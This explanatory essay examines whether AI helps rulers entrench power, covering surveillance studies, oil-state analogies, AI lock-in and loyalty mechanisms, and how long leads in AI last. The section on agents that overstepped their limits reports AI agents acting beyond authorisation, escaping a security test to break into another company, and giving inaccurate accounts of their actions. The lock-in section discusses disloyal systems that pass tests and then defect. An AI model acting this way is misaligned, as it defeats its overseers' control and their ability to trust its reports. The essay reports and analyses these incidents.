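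Counties with the first phase in place spent 11.6% more on public security after 2005 than they would have if their spending had changed as it did in other counties. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending the year before, gives 3.6%, and Xu treats the two as upper and lower bounds. Pilot counties with cameras detained about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, which nearly doubled the average of 0.13. Welfare and farm spending still grew in the counties with cameras, but more slowly. That shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so the increase can't fully account for it.

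The evidence from the cameras is more convincing than the spending figures. The pilot counties were spread fairly evenly across the country, and before the last wave their detentions had followed almost the same trend as other counties'. The spending figures cover only two years after the first phase was complete. They also rely on comparing other counties with those in about 40 prefectures that the ministry had commended for excellent work, and police forces that win commendations may be unusually energetic anyway. Neither part of the study measures whether the surveillance made local governments safer.

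By 2017 the number of detentions in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that local governments may already have arrested most dissidents, in which case control had reached a sufficient level, at least for a while. Or people may have learned to hide from the system, in which case the police would have to search harder to get the same result. His data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to rule out a third, that the other counties had caught up by installing their own cameras.

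Identifying the right people takes a lot of information, and that need alone could push a government to increase surveillance. In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, a thousand could organise a revolt. A system that finds 900 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else produces about 100,000 false alarms, so more than 99 in every 100 people it flags are harmless. Arresting everyone flagged would be the sort of indiscriminate repression that turns moderates into opponents. To cut the false alarms to about a thousand, the system must be a hundred times less likely to flag a harmless person, and the obvious way to do that is to collect more data on everybody.

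### Whether digital repression keeps regimes in power

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, studied dictatorships around the world between 2001 and 2017. They measured digital repression with an index that combined six expert ratings, including ratings of internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. Within a given country, more digital repression in one year was associated with a lower risk of protest in the next. In Cambodia, where the government briefly blocked Facebook and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet, the number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

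This is weaker evidence of cause than the Chinese studies provide, because a government that cracks down online is probably also cracking down in other ways. Cambodia, for example, also used brute force against the protesters. Frantz and colleagues found that digital repression goes together with more torture and imprisonment, so dictators seem to have added it to their older methods.

Fewer protests should mean longer-lived regimes, and dictatorships do last longer than they used to. The same three political scientists found that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 years since, according to Democracy Digest. If the risk of falling were constant within each period, it would have dropped from about 10% a year to about 4%. But coups also became rarer over that time, possibly for reasons unrelated to the internet. When the three tested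 the link between digital repression and regime survival directly, the association was small and statistically insignificant.

That doesn't show that digital repression fails to protect regimes, because so few regimes fall. Suppose that 80 dictatorships face an average 4% annual risk of collapse for 17 years, which gives about 54 collapses. If the risk were a third lower in the more digitally repressive half, that half would have about 22 collapses and the other half about 33. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. A benefit that matters a great deal to a ruler could therefore go undetected in these data.

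There is also a limit to what monitoring ordinary people can achieve. Protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, up from 16% in the previous half-century, so most still ended in some other way. Svolik's count showed that individual leaders have more to fear from insiders than from the public. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) therefore studies how rulers use online disinformation against rivals within the elite.

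### Habit and evasion

Even if surveillance works at first, it may stop working as people adjust to it. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) describes a contest in which the government sets its spending on preventive repression according to what it expects its opponents to do, and the opponents plan according to what they expect of the government. If the opponents find a new way to organise, the existing level of control may no longer be enough.

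Something similar may happen with people who aren't opponents. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that people in China follow everyday rules more closely when they know the state is monitoring them, but that this effect fades as they get used to the cameras and revise their view of how likely they are to be punished. A ruler who wanted to restore the original level of obedience would have to punish more people or watch them in some new way, but one who only wanted to stay in power might tolerate minor offences such as jaywalking.

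Xu (2022) finds that digital surveillance deters people from political participation, as human informers do, but without intruding on their lives in the same way. If he is right, digital control can deepen and spread quickly without much resistance. But Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, propose that the public's reaction depends on how intrusive a measure is and on whether people know that the state means to use it to control them. They ran two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people in China, on four kinds of digital control ranging from cameras in public places to more intrusive measures.

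Language models make broader censorship and monitoring cheaper because they can often detect irony or newly worded complaints that a list of banned words would miss. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A month earlier, OpenAI said it was banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring Western social media for calls to protest against China. These reports show that people are trying to use language models for censorship and surveillance, but not how well the models work or whether they make any government safer.

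### Models trained on censored data

Censorship also affects what an AI system learns. In 2021, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained the same kind of language software on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the Chinese government blocks, and on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that it censors. The software trained on Wikipedia placed the word "democracy" closer to positive words such as "stability", while the software trained on Baidu Baike placed it closer to "chaos". If an official used the Baidu Baike version to measure public opinion, the results would partly reflect his own government's censorship.

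In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI is dangerous to the dictators who rely on it. A ruler who gets poor information from frightened officials may hope that AI will be more accurate. But if it has learned from data distorted by fear and censorship, it will confirm what he already believes while seeming objective, and he may then act on the same mistakes with more confidence. He still faces Wintrobe's dilemma, because the data leaves out what people are afraid to say.

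Yang tested one version of the problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data from Chinese censorship. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the things it needed to learn from. Its accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people started saying what they really thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix this. Data from freer societies did help, so a ruler who extended his control to those societies and silenced them would lose some of his best training data.

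However, a ruler can observe where people go, what they buy, whether they are moving their savings abroad and whom they meet, instead of relying on what they say. Faking all of that is much harder than cheering at a rally. He can also deliberately leave some criticism uncensored. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that the Chinese authorities often allow posts about local corruption, which helps them monitor local officials. Xu notes that less visible repression gives people less reason to hide their views.

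A government could also give the public a censored model and keep an uncensored one for itself. This would probably solve much of the technical problem, but somebody would still have to commission the uncensored model and report its findings to the ruler. In a 2026 survey of research on nondemocratic politics, Sonin describes how dictators put loyal people into jobs that require competence, and restrict the media even though their bureaucracies work less well as a result. Such a ruler may have excellent tools for gathering information and still not learn what they pick up. Better tools therefore seem likely to help mainly those rulers who want to know the truth.

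### Rulers who live off machines

People are a danger to their rulers, but rulers also need them to work and pay taxes. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could end that need. Governments and companies have good reason to invest in people while people make them rich. If AI does the work, investing in AI will be more profitable, and ordinary people will have little bargaining power left. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to be badly governed.

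Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen without anyone seizing power. They think economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people in order to function. Each time an AI system replaces a worker, an official or a soldier, that dependence weakens a little. Competition makes the replacement hard to stop, because a country that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. Even the people nominally in charge might eventually lose control, so there wouldn't necessarily be a ruler who could decide to stop expanding.

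A hypothetical example shows how automation would change a ruler's incentives. An economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 depend on human labour. By crushing a general strike, the ruler would lose half of those 60, or 30 units, so he would rather grant reforms that lose him 20. Once automation has reduced the part that depends on labour to 10 units, he would lose only 5 by crushing the strike, and he no longer has an economic reason to grant the reforms.

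Ending the need for workers and taxpayers also removes one reason to control people closely. A government that lives on income tax has to know what everyone earns, but one that lives on the output of its data centres could ignore its people. It could also afford to be generous, because if automation made the economy ten times larger, reforms that once cost a fifth of output would cost 2%. A ruler could therefore settle into stable rule more easily, but we can't tell whether he would do so by pensioning people off or by repressing them.

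### What oil states did with their money

Some rulers already rely largely on rents, which are income from assets such as oil or automated production rather than from the population's work or taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that their governments could keep taxes low, spend freely on the public and pay for strong security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil-producing states were about 50% more likely than others to be autocratic.

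Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link in 2011. They followed countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, and found that rising resource income did not generally make a country more autocratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s, and that the effect appears only after that. If they are right, the effect depends heavily on who collects the rents, so a government that merely hosts a foreign company's data centres might gain little security from them.

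Oil wealth also seems to help regimes survive when oil income stops growing. Benjamin Smith (2004) studied 107 developing countries between 1960 and 1999 and found that regimes with more oil wealth lasted longer. The most dependent exporters saw more protests when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s, but their regimes were not significantly more likely to fall. This counts against the idea that a ruler who lives on rents must keep finding more of them. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes (2015) found that oil wealth protects regimes mainly by lowering the risk that a rival autocratic group will take over, and they suggest that higher military spending deters coups. AI enforcers might also lower that risk, without the ruler having to pay an army.

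Even so, rulers with plenty of oil haven't been able to ignore their people. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut Iran's production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under 2 million, and the Shah left the country the following January. His income had depended on a small workforce that he couldn't do without. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending, much of it for people who paid no income tax but could still have rioted. An automated state could presumably run its oil wells without workers who might strike, and police its streets without officers who might sympathise with rioters. In those respects, an AI-funded ruler would probably be freer than the rulers of oil states have been.

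That freedom could make him more dangerous to his neighbours. Jeff Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* (2013) found that states whose net oil exports bring in at least 10% of national income get into military disputes with other countries about 50% more often than the rest. The difference comes largely from those with revolutionary governments, which took power by force and then set out to remake their societies. Colgan's cases include Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Qaddafi. Saudi Arabia has had even more oil money but has been much more cautious.

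Colgan explains this by two opposing effects of oil. Oil money protects a leader from punishment at home if a foreign adventure goes wrong, as it protected Qaddafi after his defeat in Chad. It also gives him a valuable export trade that a war could interrupt. A leader who is content with the status quo will care more about the trade. Revolutions tend to bring ambitious, risk-taking people to power and to remove the institutions that might have restrained them, so revolutionary leaders care more about the freedom to act that oil money gives them.

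There have been only a few revolutionary oil states, most of them in the Middle East and North Africa, so a couple of unusual leaders could account for much of the pattern. But if Colgan is right, these states fought because their leaders wanted to expand and oil meant that few people at home could stop them, not because their regimes would otherwise have fallen. By the same reasoning, an AI-enabled ruler who had seized power in a coup would be less likely to settle for what they had than one who had inherited a secure position, because coups, like revolutions, favour ambitious people who are willing to take risks.

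## Whether AI systems stay loyal across decades and successions

If a ruler replaces his soldiers with machines, his safety depends on the machines' loyalty. They would have to obey him for as long as he lives and, if he wants his regime to outlive him, then obey the right successor. Human organisations are bad at staying loyal for this long because officials reinterpret their founder's wishes and their replacements often want something else.

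In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed argument that AI could do much better. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use AGI to build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Their claim is about technical feasibility, and they say much less about how likely this is. If they are right, a ruler would not have to expand just to keep control of his own forces.

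### Storing a ruler's aims

Finnveden and colleagues start with what has destabilised governments in the past: foreign invasions, the deaths of leaders, and rebellions by soldiers or subjects. New technologies can also spread new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Ruling out foreign intervention would take something like a world government, but AI could deal with much of the rest. Machines don't have to age, and soldiers can't mutiny if loyal machines have replaced them.

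The AI systems first need information about what the ruler wants, including in situations he never considered. Writing preserves only part of this. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone to work out what they would have said about a moral problem raised by a new technology. A future ruler could leave behind an entire mind to consult, such as an emulation of his own brain or an AI system that had questioned him at length about difficult cases. Whenever his instructions were unclear, the institution could start up a fresh copy of that mind and ask it.

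The stored mind must also survive hardware faults. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of the data and use the version that most of them share, since the chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. The institution can protect calculations in a similar way by breaking them into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common answer.

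This redundancy takes surprisingly little extra hardware. To keep the overall error rate constant as the number of operations w increases, the hardware has to grow only in proportion to log(w), so the total number of operations grows as w log(w). If we ignore constants, going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the duplication needed at each step, because the logarithm of a trillion is twice that of a million. Storing copies in many different places would also protect the data from fires and earthquakes.

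Finnveden and colleagues call this part of their argument solid, which seems right. But storing an order perfectly does not ensure that an AI system will follow it.

### Keeping the machines loyal

An AI system is aligned with a goal, as the term is used here, if it pursues the goal competently and fails only by accident, never by working against it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems. Finnveden and colleagues think the problem would be easier for an actor that already dominated the world. It would need AI only about as capable as a human. It could also forbid competing systems, which would let it spend years studying its own, even if that was inefficient. And the systems' values might not have to match the actor's exactly. For example, a machine meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could misjudge a few borderline cases and still do its job.

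Even a system that starts out aligned might suffer value drift, a gradual change in its goals, because it has to keep learning about the world to stay useful. If its goals are separate from the rest of its thinking, learning shouldn't affect them. But human values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions spread throughout our thinking, and if AI systems are similar, new experiences could change what they want. The concepts in a goal can also change meaning. A system ordered to protect "the state" might have trouble following that order if the state split in two.

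Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could frequently reset each system to a thoroughly tested version, so that it has little time to drift. It could probably reset a robot guard every morning. A machine planning a long war would need to remember more, so they suggest that systems that had learned less, and so had less chance to drift, could supervise it.

The institution could also put important decisions to a vote among many copies. Suppose each copy makes the wrong decision one time in ten. If their errors are independent, a majority of 21 copies will be wrong about once in 740,000 decisions. But if a tenth of each copy's errors come from a fault in the original that makes every copy go wrong at once, the error rate never falls below 1%, however many copies vote.

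| Copies voting | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, one error in ten shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.02% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 1.00% |

Finnveden and colleagues recommend using votes among copies only to guard against drift that is effectively random, and they suggest giving the voters slightly different backgrounds. For the most important decisions, they would also give copies the evidence in different orders. This would catch errors that depend on what a copy has recently read, but it would do little about a fault from the original training, which every voter would have. Resetting to a tested version has the same weakness, because it restores any fault that version already had. A secret loyalty would be an especially dangerous shared fault, because somebody would have designed it to survive these checks.

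That makes testing very important. Copies could test one another with simulated crises, such as an invitation to join a coup. Testers as capable as the system they are testing should notice any clue that would reveal the test. But they may be unable to simulate some situations, such as those that last for years. A disloyal system that could recognise such a situation might behave perfectly until it arose. Finnveden and colleagues would have other systems supervise it whenever something unprecedented happened, and they hope that tools for reading its internal computations would reveal its intentions. They think such tools could probably become good enough if the institution chose its systems partly for being easy to read, though they are significantly uncertain.

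As a last resort, the institution could shield its AI systems from whatever causes drift. If a philosophical argument made them less loyal, the institution could keep it out of their inputs. It could even halt technological progress so that the systems rarely encountered anything new. A ruler who mainly wanted to stay in power might accept that. If he also had to stop everyone else from discussing the argument, he would be expanding his control over their lives to keep the systems loyal.

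Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about alignment and preventing drift than about the rest of their case. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. They are most confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long while completely stagnating. They think it more likely than not that even a trillion years is feasible if no aliens interfere.

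### When a dictator dies

Loyal AI systems still need someone to obey after the ruler dies. Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death, though people often expect them to collapse. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* summarises Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

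The comparison makes a dictator's death look less dangerous to his regime than it is. Revolts and coups often happen because a regime is already in trouble, whereas a dictator who dies naturally in office has usually kept his supporters loyal. They then have a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly, because they could lose their privileges in a power struggle. In Uzbekistan in 2016, power passed to the prime minister within weeks of President Islam Karimov's death, even though under the constitution it should have gone to someone else.

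Most of the danger seems to come in the first year after a handover. If 13% of regimes fall in that year and 24% within five, those that survive the first year face a risk of only about 3% a year over the next four. An ordinary dictatorship could tolerate this, but a regime seeking lock-in could not, because it would face the dangerous first year after every handover. Dictators who died in office had ruled for an average of 16 years, so ten handovers would take about 160 years. A regime that faced a 13% risk at each handover and no other danger would have only about a 25% chance of surviving all ten.

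Strong institutions make a regime more likely to survive a succession. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that 22% of highly personal dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or other institutions. If each handover carried a 6% risk of collapse, a regime would have a 54% chance of surviving ten of them. With a 22% risk, the chance would be 8%.

A regime can also survive while abandoning what its founder wanted. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power after Stalin, but Nikita Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's repression and Leonid Brezhnev tightened it again. Even a successor the leader chose himself can turn against him. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor but kept real power as head of the security council. Less than three years later, during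 mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested some of his powerful allies.

### Rulers who don't age

Longer lives would delay succession, but perhaps not by much. Finnveden and colleagues cite a then-unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, which estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The economist Bryan Caplan is much more worried. According to 80,000 Hours, he sees an 80% chance that, with life extension, Stalin would still be ruling Russia.

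Sandberg's estimate is plausible for past dictators, because they usually lost power in some other way before old age ended their rule. It may be a poor guide to a ruler with AI enforcers. Suppose a dictator's enemies give him an 8% chance of losing power each year and ageing adds another 2%. He will last ten years on average, or 12.5 if he doesn't age. If AI enforcers cut the risk from enemies to 0.5%, he will last an average of 40 years with ageing and 200 without it. These rates are invented, and in reality the risk from ageing rises over time, but the safer a ruler is from other people, the more he gains from not ageing.

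Ageing already matters more for the longest-serving rulers. Among dictators since the Cold War who had ruled for at least twenty years, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that death in office was the most common way to leave power, at 31%. The share was 50% among those who were also at least 65 and had concentrated power in their own hands. In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, Nyrup reports that dictators' average age has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, and attributes this mainly to better medicine and to dictators' better strategies for staying in power.

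Long-lived rulers would not necessarily become less repressive or aggressive. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression increases towards the end of long reigns, and they think this is because these leaders have few other ways left to survive. Nyrup links older dictators to more repression and more international conflict. A ruler who depended less on human supporters might not need to increase repression in the same way, but he would have more time to start a war.

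AI could make the handover safer. Most autocrats avoid naming a successor because that person might gather support and try to take power early. A ruler with AI enforcers could record the name secretly and have the enforcers start obeying the successor only when he died. Until then, the successor would gain no power from being chosen, and supporters would have no one to rally around. The ruler could also appoint no human successor and leave decisions to a stored copy of his mind.

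A ruler who no longer needs his supporters may also lose the people who make handovers go smoothly. If he has replaced them with machines, the handover depends on his instructions being clear and on the machines following them. Nobody could correct a mistake afterwards, and the ruler couldn't test the arrangement in a real succession while he was alive.

### Agents that overstepped their limits

The AI systems of 2026 do not obey nearly well enough for such a plan. In September, after internal tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what its users had authorised without checking first. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

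Other models had already overstepped their limits outside the laboratory. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI admitted one of its agents had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic has also disclosed incidents in which test versions of its models got into other organisations' online platforms. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be training offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

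These agents were mostly trying too hard to finish their tasks, and no one has reported one trying to overthrow its owner. A ruler may find that easier to live with than a mutiny like the one that brought down Ceaușescu, whose soldiers stopped carrying out orders. But a robot patrol that crossed a border because that was the quickest way to complete its mission could start a war the ruler didn't want. If it also misreported where it had been, he might not know about the crossing until the other country responded.

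This may be more than an early engineering fault. OpenAI's tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before the public could use it. The company said it would investigate what had made the model worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. By mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported. But Bloomberg gives no results for how well the new model stays within its limits. Keeping a model offline limits what it can do when it disobeys but doesn't make it obedient, and a ruler can't keep an AI police force offline because it has to act in the world.

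There are also reasons to think the trouble will last. OpenAI found it hard to make its models persist at difficult tasks and still stay within the scope of what they were asked to do. Any ruler would want both from AI enforcers. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks, so obedience had not improved with capability. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It adds that a rigorous safety case is difficult to make because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

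The disagreement is about whether the chance of an undetected fault falls from one generation of AI to the next. If it stays the same, a ruler who keeps replacing his AI enforcers will eventually get a generation that brings him down. If his engineers learn from experience and the chance falls fast enough, that may never happen. Two or three bad results in one year are worrying, but they can't show which of these is happening.

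Outsiders have little other evidence. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, has catalogued 59 public incidents in which agents caused harm that their operators did not intend. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of them, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI alone has had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", but no court has yet tested the claim.

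Better evidence may come from the four outside organisations that OpenAI agreed in November to let into its laboratories. One of them, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months to examine whether the company's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they won't have the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.

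Even if AI disobedience is a lasting problem, a ruler wouldn't necessarily have to take more territory or control more people. He would have to keep improving the oversight of his own machines, which is consolidation. This could still lead to expansion if the overseers needed much more computing power than he had, or if he had to control what other people built to protect his machines from it.

Human experts who checked the machines would have the same power over the ruler that his engineers have, and machine checkers might share the faults they were looking for. He could limit the danger by finding a generation of enforcers that worked and never replacing it, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest a sufficiently cautious institution might. If each replacement carried a 2% risk of a fatal fault, a ruler who stopped after ten would have about an 82% chance of avoiding such a fault. But his enforcers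 would then stay the same while his rivals' AI improved, so stopping would be safe only if his lead was very large or nobody was catching up.

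## How long a lead in AI lasts

If a ruler keeps the same AI enforcers while his rivals improve theirs, how long he stays ahead depends on the catch-up lag, the time a follower needs to match what the leader in AI can do now. With a lag of six months he would soon have an equal, but a lag of thirty years might last the rest of his life. To stay ahead longer, he can keep investing in his own AI or slow his rivals down. Either may require him to control more chips, energy, trade or research than he does now.

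Whoever leads in AI could relax if that lead became a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to prevail over all rivals combined and to keep that position. Whether a lead fades or becomes decisive depends partly on how economies grow once AI does most of the work.

### Steady leads and widening ones

If one country is a year behind another on the same growth path, and both economies grow continuously at 30% a year, the leader's economy will stay e^0.3, or about 1.35, times the size of the follower's. If the leader stops growing and the follower doesn't, the follower will catch up within a year.

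A lead behaves differently if the growth rate rises with output, as it does in Forethought's model. A more general form of that model is dY/dt = aY^(1+φ), where Y is output, a is a constant and φ measures how strongly output raises the growth rate. Growth is exponential if φ is zero, but if φ is above zero, output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. No real economy can do that, so the equation applies at most until something limits growth.

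Let x be the time left until the leader's modelled output diverges. Output is then proportional to x^(−1/φ). A follower with a catch-up lag of τ still has x + τ to go, so the leader's economy is larger by a factor of

((x + τ) / x)^(1/φ).

With φ at 1 and a lag of one year, this comes to 1.25 when the leader has four years left and 11 when it has a tenth of a year left. At that later point the follower is still exactly one year behind and is growing faster than ever, but the leader has gone through more than three doublings in the year that separates them.

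Under either kind of growth, the size of the lead depends on how many times output doubles during the lag. The table shows how many times larger the leader's economy is when both economies grow at the same constant rate.

| Time for output to double | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 years (30% growth) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.35 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |
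| 1 month | 16 | 128 | 4,096 |

A four-month lead matters very little today, when output takes decades to double, but it would be overwhelming if output doubled every month.

Growth like that has to end, and the lead then shrinks. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, the follower needs only the length of the lag to reach them too. Forethought considers a country that has grown to 90% of world output and then runs out of things to invent. Other countries would catch up unless it had already used its lead to take most of the solar system's resources. So even a leader that is pulling away may have a reason to expand, because it can't count on staying this far ahead.

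### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Tom Davidson's Forethought paper on this question uses the accelerating model with φ equal to 1 and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop the leader. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI of this kind to speed up growth much.

One reason for doubt is that physical processes may be slow to speed up. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to accelerate mathematics and computer science more than drug development, where researchers have to wait for experiments. If mines, factories and trials hold back the rest of the economy in the same way, φ could be close to zero, and the leader would be back to a steady ratio. Davidson thinks it plausible that factories and robots could eventually double in weeks, but he doesn't claim to have shown it.

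Because other countries could trade as a bloc, the leader would still need more than half of world output. Davidson points out that Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output, now about a quarter of the world's, grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70%.

But the British case shows how a lead can end. Britain banned skilled textile workers from emigrating, and later banned exports of textile machinery. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, sailed to America anyway and soon built cotton machinery in Rhode Island from memory. Britain lifted both bans in the first half of the nineteenth century, and the American economy overtook Britain's later that century.

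A leader that stopped trading would also lose access to things it can't make alone, such as advanced chips. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level, leaving the leader's share unchanged. If output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. If it doubled every month, it would recover in about seven weeks, and a government might accept that delay in order to dominate the world. However, other countries could still trade with each other, so they would probably lose less than the leader. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely withdraw gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

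The objection he takes most seriously is that followers can copy and steal. He writes that when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, even a graph of how performance rose with computing time made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to its model, customers can train their own models on its answers. Followers can also take chips and robots apart to copy them.

The leader will be tempted to sell AI services abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there, and AI is worth more when combined with them. Davidson gives the example of an American AI system that tells workers in Germany how to build robots with German machines. The American company earns a fee, but the robots are in Germany, as are any robots they go on to build. The American government would struggle to block such sales, but Davidson thinks a group that had seized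 power in a coup might be able to, because obedient AI would give it unusual control over the economy.

A reader of Forethought's paper argued on the forum LessWrong that leaks and spying would mostly stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. This seems right about secrets inside the laboratory, but automating the research does less to protect anything the leader sells. If software progress slowed before the leader had built its new factories, followers could also get equally good AI while most of the construction was still to come.

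If a group of countries tried this together, some members could later turn on the others. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the world economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may prefer not to start, much as the members of the junta with powers of 3, 4 and 5 left one another alone. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises enforced by AI might reassure them. A single country wouldn't need the reassurance, because its government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

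### How quickly followers have caught up

No economy runs on AI yet, so nobody can measure these lags directly. But researchers track how long AI models stay ahead of one another. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into one index of what language models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 changes at the top by June 2026. The median lead in that period lasted about seven weeks.

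A model leads for seven weeks, but a company can lead for longer by releasing a new model that beats its own. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI held first place with successive models for about seven months, from April 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed them in November. Epoch counts every increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

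How far open-weight models lag matters more for a leader who wants to stop, because anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that these models were about three months behind the best closed ones, or 7 points on its index. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months, or 8 points.

These figures may be too low. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so they would need almost seven months to gain 8 points. Developers can also train, on purpose or by accident, for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. By that estimate, the real lag would be seven or eight months.

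In hacking, open models' lag behind closed ones seemed to be shrinking until this autumn. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The stronger of the two, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

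AISI cautioned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of hacking ability. There is no longer much sign that the gap is closing, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so comparing their results doesn't show that it has widened again.

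The gap between countries is similar. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

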